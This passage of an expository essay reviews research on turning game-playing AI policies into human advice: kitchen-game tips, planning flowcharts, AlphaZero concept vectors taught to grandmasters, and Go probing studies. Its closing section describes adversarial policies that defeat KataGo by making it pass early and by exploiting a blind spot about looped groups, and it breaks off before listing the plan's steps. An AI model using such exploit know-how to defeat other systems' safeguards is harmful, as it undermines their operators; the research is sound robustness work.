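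Bastani and colleagues conclude that players combined the tip with their own experience to work out more of the strategy. Some of this may have needed little insight, because a server who is busy cooking leaves more of the plating to the sous-chef. The perfect rounds, finished in 34 steps, are better evidence for the conclusion. The researchers' own description of the best strategy without the chef has eight points, and the tip covers only part of one, so players who achieved a perfect round had to get the rest right themselves.

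A follow-up experiment with 1,496 people tested whether players would do better if more of them followed the tip. Some received a bonus for following it in the first two rounds without the chef, some read that most of the best players had adopted it, and some got both. In the final round, after the payments had stopped, the bonus raised compliance by 18 per cent but saved only 0.4 steps. The combination raised compliance by 13 per cent and saved almost no steps. The tip to have the server cook twice evidently helps only players who also rearrange everyone else's work.

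### From a planning strategy to a flowchart

Falk Lieder's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen studies a different kind of policy, one for planning, which specifies what information to look up before making a decision and when to stop looking. In their main test, the player chooses one of six routes for a monkey to climb a tree. Each route has three stops, and each stop has a hidden reward or loss that the player can pay a dollar to reveal before choosing. The aim is to find a good route without paying to reveal too many stops.

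In one version of the game, the stakes increase at each level. A stop on the first level wins or loses 2 or 4 dollars, one on the second 4 or 8, and one on the third 24 or 48. In another version the stakes decrease in the same way, and in a third they are the same at every level. The tree has only twelve hidden values, so a computer can calculate the best planning policy exactly. But the policy covers more than 16 million states of knowledge and, like a chess tablebase, comes without an explanation.

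*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020) introduced AI-Interpret, a program that approximates a policy with a short logical formula.

1. The policy plays 64 games, and the program records its choices.
2. The program describes every choice with yes-or-no features from a vocabulary that the researchers designed.
3. It sorts the choices into groups with similar descriptions.
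4. It searches for formulas that accept the policy's choices and reject worse ones, and runs each formula to see how much it earns.
5. Among formulas that earn about the same, it picks the one with the fewest features.
6. If this formula earns at least about 70 per cent of what the policy earns, the program stops. Otherwise it discards the group of choices that the vocabulary describes worst and returns to step 4.

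For the version with increasing stakes, one part of the formula is

`among(not(is_observed), has_largest_depth)`

The researchers translated one part of the policy by hand as "Is it on the highest level among unobserved nodes?", where a node is a stop on the tree, and another part as "Was the previously observed value a 48?" Following the finished flowchart amounts to looking at the stops at the top of the tree until you find a 48, then climbing.

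AI-Interpret discards groups of choices that it cannot describe briefly, so the flowchart may omit some of the policy's behaviour. The method needs to do this to find short descriptions that work. On twelve test problems, it always found an acceptable formula, while an earlier method that had to account for all the recorded choices found one in 27 per cent of runs.

### How well people used the flowcharts

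Skirzyński and colleagues tested a flowchart for each version of the game, in experiments with 157, 146 and 119 people. About half the participants in each experiment could see the flowchart while they played ten games, and the others had no help. The scores below are points per game, and those for human players are medians.

| Stakes | People without help | People with the flowchart | Computer following the flowchart | Computed policy |
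|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 33.25 | 36.80 | 39.17 | 39.97 |
| Decreasing | 22.85 | 24.45 | 28.47 | 30.14 |
| The same at every level | 4.00 | 6.20 | 7.03 | 9.33 |

The flowchart made a significant difference with increasing stakes and with equal stakes, but not with decreasing stakes, where people's habit of looking at the nearest rewards first is already a good strategy.

A computer can follow the flowchart exactly, so the table shows separately how much was lost by simplifying the policy and how much by readers not following the flowchart. With increasing stakes, people with the flowchart closed 53 per cent of the gap between unaided players and the computed policy. Simplification accounts for 12 per cent of the gap, and readers' departures from the flowchart account for the remaining 35. With equal stakes, readers closed 41 per cent of the gap, simplification accounts for 43 per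 cent, and readers' departures account for 16. However, both groups in the equal-stakes experiment had much longer training, and those with the flowchart worked through its questions one at a time.

These shares may overstate how much the content of the flowcharts contributed. The comparison groups received no advice at all, and they earned their bonus for scoring points, whereas people with the flowchart earned theirs for following it.

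A fourth experiment, with 440 people, compared flowcharts with feedback. After choosing a route, people in the feedback group learned whether their first move had been right, and waited through a time penalty if it had not. Across the three versions, the median score was 20.10 with a flowchart and 14.25 with feedback. The comparison favored the flowcharts, because the feedback was about which route to take but people needed to know where to look.

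### From a flowchart to written steps

The flowcharts are awkward to use. A reader has to think of a stop to inspect and then work through the questions to see whether to click on it. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, wrote a program that converts the formula into steps. It uses the recorded games to find the order in which parts of the formula apply and the condition that marks the end of each step, then removes features that make the description fit the games less well. For increasing stakes, the result is

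`among(not(is_observed), has_largest_depth)`
`UNTIL (are_leaves_observed OR is_previous_observed_max)`

The "leaves" are the stops at the top of the tree. A dictionary that the researchers prepare for each task turns the formula into English. One task was to plan a cheap road trip ending at any of several airport cities, where hotel prices vary most. The instructions began "Look up the prices of the most distant hotels" and ended by telling people to stop once they had seen all of those prices or found the lowest possible one. With other words in the dictionary, the same formula became advice to look at the longest-term interest rates first when choosing a mortgage.

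Before building the program, Becker and colleagues tested whether people find steps easier to follow than a flowchart. They gave 21 people the flowchart for equal stakes and another 21 a handwritten set of steps for the same strategy. With the steps, 85 per cent of clicks agreed with the strategy, compared with 69 per cent with the flowchart, and people took 21 seconds per game instead of 32.

The researchers hid the purpose of the game in this test. Participants believed they were entering a pass-code by clicking on coloured circles, and did not know that the numbers underneath were rewards. The clicks of those who followed the steps would still have earned an average of 6.6 points, compared with 4.2 for people in an earlier experiment who were trying to score. The computer helped by updating the colours to show which circles had the relevant features. Even so, these participants carried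 out a good strategy without knowing what it was for, so a reader who does better while following instructions has not necessarily understood them.

In the main experiment, 109 people planned road trips and chose mortgages. Half of them saw the generated instructions, which they were free to ignore. Those who saw the instructions picked the cheapest mortgage 81 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the others, and averaged 276 points on the road trips, compared with 237.

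The researchers had designed the mortgage task so that the long-term rates mattered most. Advice that anyone could have written, such as "Think about the long term", might have helped nearly as much. The experiment did not include such advice as a control, so it cannot show how much of the improvement depended on the computed policy. Becker and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people understood why the strategy worked or just followed the text. They did not test participants once the instructions were gone.

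### Teaching the strategy by practice

Lieder's group has also built computer tutors, which do take the help away. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier tutor that praised people for good clicks and made them wait after bad ones. People it trained planned better in a different version of the game.

*Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects* (Heindrich and Lieder, 2024) applied the idea to a problem that a financial institution had faced. A manager has to choose among several projects and can pay experts to rate them on various criteria, but the experts differ in price and reliability. The computed strategy is always to buy the rating that would most improve the choice, after subtracting its cost, if the manager had to decide immediately afterwards. The tutor taught this strategy to about 100 people, and their decision strategies improved significantly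 compared with those of two control groups.

These tutors show that people can learn a computed strategy well enough to use it without help. They are weaker evidence about written advice, because learners get feedback on each practice choice and may learn the strategy from that feedback without putting it into words.

### Correcting a mistake or stating the strategy

The right kitchen tip depends on the reader as well as the teacher. A player who already had the server cook twice would gain nothing from being told to do so, even though the tip would still be true. In the kitchen study, the algorithm found the same tips whether it used the worst quarter of players, the worst half or all of them. But a group with different habits could need a different tip from the same teacher.

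Choosing such a tip therefore requires knowing what readers do now. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) applies methods like AI-Interpret to people's clicks to describe the strategies they use. The process took about six days, compared with about 120 for the same kind of study done by hand. A writer with descriptions of both the teacher's and the reader's strategies could compare the two directly.

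The flowcharts describe a whole strategy, whoever reads them, but their effect still depended on how poor readers' own habits were. The strategy for increasing stakes is so short that it also works as a correction, because people tend to look at the nearest rewards and the flowchart directs them to the farthest. The kitchen's full strategy is longer, with eight points. Bastani and colleagues did not test a page listing them all, and their pilot studies suggest that many players could not have used it.

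A successful tip shows that someone has found an important difference between the teacher's play and the reader's. It is little evidence that they understand the rest of the policy, and in this case a program found the tip by trying every candidate. A tip with a high estimated benefit can also describe the policy inaccurately. The program's second choice for the disrupted version was "Sous-chef should plate once", although the sous-chef plates twice in the best strategy.

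A text that covers the whole strategy can be checked more thoroughly than a tip, because a computer can run it without a human reader, whereas a tip has to be combined with a player before it can be scored. But the flowcharts and instructions contain no reasons. "Look at the top until you find a 48" leaves out why the top is worth checking, which is that the stakes are highest there. If the large rewards moved to the bottom, someone who knew this would look there first, while someone who had only memorised the rule would keep looking at the top.

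The kitchen study shows that people can carry a rule over to a situation where it no longer works. After players had completed three rounds with a full staff, the researchers asked them to imagine that the chef had left and to choose the best tip for the new situation. The most popular choice was "Server shouldn't cook", which is right only when the chef is there.

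## AlphaZero's chess ideas taught to grandmasters

Few players had seen the kitchen game or the monkey's tree before they took part, so a good tip could teach them a lot. Grandmasters, by contrast, have studied chess for most of their lives and can draw on centuries of theory. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. They taught with example positions instead of written advice, but AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level and the score depended on moves the grandmasters chose for themselves.

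AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, and both guide a tree search. The network processes the position through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A concept vector assigns a weight to each activation in one layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score that should be high when a particular idea is present.

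### Human concepts inside the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) first looked for ideas that people already had. They used more than 100 concepts that a short program can calculate, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept and each layer, they fitted a probe, which is a weighted sum of that layer's activations that predicts the concept's value. They fitted most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others.

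The probes predicted many of the concepts well. Probes fitted to the raw board, or to the network before training, generally did much worse, so AlphaZero's training must have made this information easier to read. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the number of each type of piece on the board. The weights were close to the piece values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns.

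A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose a move. The researchers also learned little from the probes about the second half of the network, where probe accuracy typically stopped rising. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select moves or calculate things they did not probe for. When they divided the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

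In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a sharper change in a different program, an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. Their best method recognised well-defined concepts about 80 to 85 per cent of the time in the early layers. By layer 15, its accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, not far above guessing. Accuracy was also lower in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, than in ordinary chess, falling from 84 to 72 per cent for knights on well-protected advanced squares.

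Lomasov and colleagues conclude that a network thinks less like a human as it gets better at chess. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they compared layers of a single program rather than weaker and stronger players. The later layers may drop information no longer needed to pick a move, or hold it in a form that the probes could not detect. Still, someone who relied on familiar concepts to write advice could miss much of what the network computes just before it picks a move.

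### From a preferred line to a concept vector

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could learn something new from such a network. Probing can't answer this, because someone has to define the concept before fitting the probe. Schut and colleagues instead started from AlphaZero's choices. AlphaZero's search selects one line (a sequence of moves and replies) and rejects others. They assumed that some concept explains this choice and that a weighted sum of activations can detect it.

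Let *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> be the activations in one layer after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> the activations after *t* moves of a worse line. The concept vector *v* is the solution to

minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, subject to *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> for every step *t* up to *T*.

The quantity ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> is the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. Keeping it small tends to make the vector sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero. The researchers look for the sparsest vector that scores the chosen line at least as high as the worse line at every step. A vector of zeros would satisfy all the conditions as written, so a working version needs some way to exclude it, such as a minimum difference between the scores.

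Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer produces only three numbers:

| | Chosen line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | 5, 2, 9 | 6, 1, 3 |
| After two moves | 4, 6, 8 | 2, 7, 2 |

The first number is lower in the chosen line after one move, and the second is lower after two. Only the third is higher both times, so the vector (0, 0, 1) meets the conditions with a single non-zero weight.

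For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality, so that the chosen line scores lower. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them might be arbitrary. They also compared the chosen line with several worse ones that branched off at different points.

The extra comparisons matter because one of the layers they used has 16,384 activations, which makes it easy to find a combination that fits a few lines by accident. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, therefore tested the method on concepts people had already labelled. In that layer, the vectors ranked new positions correctly 99 per cent of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92 per cent for a set of strategic themes, and 76 per cent for the concepts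 used by Stockfish, a conventional chess program.

The earlier version also tested whether the vectors affect AlphaZero's choices. The researchers shifted the activations slightly in the direction of a strategic theme, and the network solved more puzzles on that theme, especially when the vector had ranked new positions accurately. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a successful probe, but the test covered familiar themes, not the new concepts.

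### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Many of the resulting vectors still represented known concepts or applied to only one position. A teachability filter removed most of them by checking whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from each one:

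1. Find example positions, called prototypes, in which the vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a worse line at every step.
2. Choose as the student the latest saved version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that picks the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions.
3. Train the student on some of the prototypes to match the finished program's move probabilities.
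4. Test it on the remaining prototypes, counting how often it picks the finished program's move.

Almost any lesson from a much stronger player should help, so for comparison the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on prototypes improved more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they did as well on the test positions as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 further steps of self-play training.

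Training on prototypes also improved performance on random positions more than training on random positions did. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the prototypes being unusually instructive, regardless of the concept they shared. The teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

To filter concepts for novelty, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from games between grandmasters through the network. For each group of games, they extracted a set of basic directions that accounts for the activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions in each set. A concept passed if AlphaZero's set gave the smaller error for every number of directions allowed.

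The second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. Passing the second filter means that the vector fits the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in the human games, but it does not prove that no person has ever had the idea.

### The grandmasters' scores

The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik, a former world champion, had worked on the 2022 study of AlphaZero, and Gukesh later became world champion. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The players received different concepts so that the study could cover more of them.

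In phase 1, a player chose a move in each puzzle. In phase 2, the player saw the same puzzles again with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated. In phase 3, the player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between phases 1 and 3 at random, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. The published scores are anonymous:

| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
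|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the players solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 47 per cent afterwards. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and describe it as statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Scores changed by whole puzzles, rising on eight concepts, falling on two and staying level on three, so the usual calculation across the 13 concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain might still be significant, but by a much smaller margin. The researchers call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

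They also acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that phase 2 may have prepared the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with top grandmasters, who routinely look for such moves. But a player who has just seen AlphaZero choose surprising moves several times has good reason to choose one next time, even without learning the concept being taught.

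A control group could have settled this by spending phase 2 studying AlphaZero's lines in random positions from its games, then taking the same test. The researchers made this comparison for the machine students but not for the grandmasters. If we use the grandmasters' phase 1 score in place of a control score, they closed 29 per cent of the gap between that score and AlphaZero's, which is 100 per cent by definition. The 29 per cent includes any benefit from practice or from a new willingness to play strange moves.

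Another kind of control is an explanation with no content. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used one in a lesson on two basic chess tactics. A computer recommended moves to three groups of learners. One group got no explanation, one got an empty explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous," and one got a useful explanation such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the lesson did not test knowledge extracted from a program.

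The scoring in the grandmaster study also does not fully separate predicting AlphaZero's move from playing well. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so a different move of equal strength scored nothing. In phase 3, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but then chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest the players may have fallen back on familiar strategies.

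### Teaching without words

The players received no written description of any concept. Schut and colleagues wanted to avoid the errors that an explanation might introduce, and their method does not produce one. They also doubt that words could describe the concepts adequately. They say one concept is hard to label without oversimplifying it, and describe it only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

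The researchers did try to describe another concept, which one player seemed to learn, improving from none of four puzzles solved to two of four. They described it as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the player's own pieces. Strong players already try to do this, so the description would be of little use as advice.

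The puzzles are much more specific. In one, the grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

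In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of its own king, which players normally try to avoid. The researchers admit it is not clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They calculated how the vector relates to vectors for known concepts and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. A writer could start from these links, but a player could not tell from them when to make the bishop move.

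Schut and colleagues conclude that one player probably did not learn a second concept, which involved giving up material for space. In phase 1, the player found AlphaZero's pawn move but missed some of the ideas behind it. In phase 3, the player considered a similar pawn move but rejected it because Black could try to hold on to the extra material.

If the successful players did learn something, no one stated what it was. A computer found the vectors and selected the positions, so the researchers could teach a concept without understanding it. Improvement in a study like this is therefore evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero, but not that anyone can explain the concepts it uses. Guid's bishop-and-knight instructions do put the ideas into words, but there are no results from learners.

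### Commentary that readers judge

In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) used concept vectors and a language model to explain chess moves in words. They took familiar concepts such as king safety from Stockfish and found a vector for each in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. To explain a move, their system calculates how much the move changes each concept's score. It then gives GPT-4o the concepts whose scores changed most, along with Leela's evaluation, and asks for a comment.

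Five good amateur players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness averaged 0.36 for GPT-4o alone, 0.43 when it had Leela's evaluation, and 0.60 when it also had the concepts. Comments from an online chess forum averaged 0.62. The players found the concept-guided comments more relevant and more complete than the forum's. The study did not test whether reading the comments improved anyone's chess. The system can mention only concepts from a fixed human list, so it could not have described the ideas that Schut and colleagues were looking for.

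In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) replace ratings with a test of whether an explanation holds in new positions. They show a language model four positions that arise after Stockfish's best move and four that arise after a weaker one. The model proposes features that separate the two groups and writes each as a small program. The researchers then run the programs on 24 new positions. Eight of these come from lines that begin with the best move but later go wrong, which catches features that merely happen to accompany that move. A feature's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

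When asked directly, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored only 3.1 per cent. One feature it gave was that White's queen stood on one particular square and Black's on another, which was true of the examples but also of every position in which the line had gone wrong. Features based on the commentary method of Kim and colleagues scored 5.1 per cent, although this score counts any comment that Fable 5 could not turn into an accurate program as zero.

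In Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, the language model first builds a collection of general features. BinProp keeps the features that are more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, then picks those that fit the move being explained. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6 per cent. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations in 60 per cent of their choices, but the margin of error puts the figure between 49 and 71 per cent, so they may have had no preference.

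The researchers also used the features in a simple formula to evaluate positions. When the features had higher scores, the formula's choice between two lines matched Stockfish's more often. The formula stands in for a reader who plays slightly better when given better explanations, but no person or language model used the explanations to play. Press and Golubev also say that their score does not measure whether the features match the engine's own reasoning.

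In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) combined the player and the commentator in one system, QUEEN. They connected a small language model to Leela's activations and trained it to answer questions about positions. The model then learned to write explanations through a process similar to search, in which it explains the positions that follow its most promising moves, combines these into an explanation of the current position, and trains on the result. Over seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster in online blitz games.

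QUEEN writes its explanation before it names its move, so the text may help it choose. But it also has access to the activations of Leela, a program that plays at a nearly superhuman level, and its strength could come mostly from those. Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated the explanations by QUEEN's own play, its success at puzzles and a language model's ratings. To find out how much chess knowledge the explanations convey, someone would have to give them to a player who cannot see Leela's activations.

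### Text that readers play from

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) scored explanations by how well readers played. For each puzzle, Stockfish supplied its best moves and up to three likely replies by the opponent at each turn. A language model turned these lines into a short text, and a reader played the puzzle with the text in view. At each turn, the researchers tried up to three opponent replies and continued with the one that the reader handled worst.

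The score is the chance of winning from the final position, according to Stockfish. The table gives the averages for two language models as readers, with OpenAI's o3 as the writer:

| What the reader received | o3 as reader | gpt-oss-120b as reader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| A list of relevant concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Text written from the concepts | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Text written from Stockfish's lines | 0.813 | 0.580 |
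| Stockfish's lines as data | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Best play by Stockfish | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Thirty university students also solved puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics, some with no text, some with the book's solutions and some with texts by o3. Each student worked under all three conditions, and the researchers rotated which puzzles appeared in each condition. The average scores were 0.437 with no text, 0.531 with the book's solutions and 0.513 with o3's texts, and Stockfish's best play scored 0.722. The book's solutions closed 33 per cent of the gap between the no-text score and Stockfish's, and o3's texts closed 27 per cent.

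When the opponent always made the expected reply, the order changed, and o3's texts did better than the book's, at 0.604 against 0.573. o3's texts spelled out every move, while the book's were shorter and focused on the main idea. That idea may have been more useful once the game left the expected path. Mistakes may also have hurt o3's texts. One text called a black knight a pawn, and a participant noticed errors of this kind.

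Each of these texts describes a single puzzle and names the moves to play, so they are not advice in the sense used here. One starts with a queen capture on a particular square, then gives the answer to each of three replies. A reader can follow it without learning anything that would help in the next puzzle, and Cui and colleagues did not test readers on puzzles the text did not cover.

The lists of concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", are closer to general advice. They made almost no difference to o3 but helped the weaker model more, especially after o3 had turned them into text. Cui and colleagues attribute part of that improvement to o3 adding moves from its own knowledge of chess, not from Stockfish.

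## Go: what players and researchers have drawn from the programs

In May 2021 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, challenged other researchers to know everything that the best Go program has learned about Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo was the strongest program available to the public. It learned by playing against itself and, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with tree search.

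The understanding had to cover the best program at the time. Fully understanding a program that a newer one had overtaken would earn only a "silver medal". Researchers could also build a program that was easier to understand, as long as it was the best.

Filan listed two things that a successful researcher could do. The first was to predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who mirrors its moves. The second was to write a new program that plays the same way without copying the network's numbers. Programs and trees that imitate neural policies don't demonstrate the second ability, because a computer builds them by querying the network and nobody has to understand it.

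### What would count as knowing

Several people doubted that anyone could meet the challenge. One objection was that much of a network's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features. The weights would be whatever numbers best predict the winner, and there is no reason to expect them to have a shorter description. Chess endgame tables seemed an even clearer case, since it is hard to say what there is to understand in them beyond how they are built.

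Some replies proposed a weaker goal, a system that could answer any question about a game, a move or a principle as the program understands it. A person would not have to keep all the answers in mind at once, but would still have to know what to ask. Roycroft had a similar resource in his chess endgame table but achieved only partial mastery.

Other critics said it was unclear what it meant for a network to "know" something, and that turning its knowledge into statements might be like trying to write down an athlete's instincts. Filan agreed that the word needed a better definition and considered finding one part of the challenge. He would accept statements of the form "in this situation, that is a good idea". He would have been surprised if the work took less than ten person-years.

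Another difficulty is that some of a program's behaviour is arbitrary. If developers trained KataGo again from different random starting weights, the new version might play equally well but choose different moves in many positions, and no principle of Go would explain the difference. Filan said he would be happy with an inexact description that captured the relevant details.

The proposal closest to the advice test was to compress the program's knowledge into, say, a one-year course for professional players. Its proposer was optimistic because the course could leave out information that is not really knowledge and could use concepts that professionals already have. To satisfy Michie's criterion, graduates of the course would have to outplay professionals who had spent the year studying the program's games without it. The evidence so far concerns whether the program's network contains familiar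 concepts and how much professionals have learned without a course.

### Looking for Go players' words in the networks

For *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected 9,524 full-size games on which volunteer reviewers had written 458,182 comments. They gave the positions to two networks, one trained to imitate human moves and one trained by reinforcement learning, and fitted probes to every layer. Each probe was trained to predict whether the comment on a position mentioned a particular word. They tested 30 common Go terms and 60 other words for comparison.

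They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a position whose comment contains the word above one whose comment does not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Term | Rough meaning | Network trained on human moves | Network trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
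| Cut | Move that keeps two groups apart | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Require an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the comparison words, and probes did worse on an untrained network. Tomlin and colleagues also wrote simple rules to detect four patterns on the board, such as walls and cuts. Probes detected these patterns almost perfectly, with average scores of 0.96 and 0.98. They detected the patterns best from early layers and predicted the words in the comments best from later layers. The researchers conclude that the networks contain high-level abstractions similar to those people use when they discuss a game.

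Some of the high scores may come from probes simply detecting that there are few stones on the board. The three most predictable terms in their published selection are "pincer", "joseki" (a standard local sequence) and "fuseki" (the opening), all of which commentators use mostly early in a game. The comments are also unreliable labels, because reviewers often don't mention what both players can see. As with AlphaZero, even an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information.

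Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, started from the network's evaluations instead of human words, with the aim of teaching people new ideas. They selected ten stones in a position and had KataGo evaluate the board with every possible combination of those stones removed. From the results they calculated how much each combination contributes beyond its parts. For two stones, the effect is

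*v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither),

where *v* is KataGo's estimate of White's advantage. If the four values were 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the pair would add 0.5 that neither stone supplies alone.

One position typically needed between 100 and 250 such patterns, which Zhou and colleagues considered too many to teach. So they looked for groups of stones that recurred in many patterns, and asked professional players to interpret them. The players could make sense of some groups. In one position, KataGo valued a shape less with an extra white stone than without it, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. But they could not see why one trio of stones favoured White and another favoured Black.

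The confusing cases could be new knowledge or artifacts of the method. Removing stones creates positions that would never occur in a game, and KataGo's evaluations of them may be unreliable. The researchers had to correct for one such distortion that appeared when one side had far more stones than the other. They did not test whether learning any of the shapes improved anyone's play.

### How professionals' play changed

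Professional Go players began learning from the programs before researchers had explained them. AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs followed by the end of 2017. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how human play changed. They analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

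For each position, KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The quality score is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo estimates 54 per cent for its own move and 51 per cent for the professional's, the professional scores 97.

The quality of players' moves changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. The researchers compared the first new move in each game, meaning the move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game, with all the other moves. After the programs appeared, the new moves improved by 1.11 points on average and the others by 0.60. New moves had been 0.61 points worse than the others, and this gap shrank to 0.09. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. A gain of 0.60 points is small for one move, but such gains can add up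 because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

These players might simply have memorised the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the remaining moves still rose.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
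- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. These improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from KataGo's games against itself to the record, dated just before the programs appeared. Human play after that date still looked about as novel as before.

Together these results rule out the idea that players only recited whole openings, but players could still have copied on a smaller scale. A corner sequence can recur in games whose full-board positions all differ, so a player can use a memorised sequence in a new game. A player might also have memorised another program's move that KataGo ranks second. The researchers conclude only that memorisation cannot be the sole explanation.

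There is also no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, although the timing makes another cause unlikely. Because the measure relies on KataGo's evaluations, it would count any shift towards moves KataGo rates highly as an improvement, even in positions where those ratings are wrong.

If the programs did cause the change, people learned from them without anyone writing down what the programs had learned. The comparison group in Michie's criterion can therefore achieve roughly the same change, and the one-year course would have to produce a larger one to pass.

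### A plan for beating KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues' *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) provided a hard test of Filan's first condition, predicting the program's response to an unfamiliar strategy. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the games, and used KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies.

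The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. After the researchers blocked this trick, further training produced another attack. The new adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. With 10 million steps, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

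The adversary was a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and on a public server it ranked with beginners. Its success depended on a particular mistake that KataGo makes about a group of stones that forms a closed loop. The plan has three steps:

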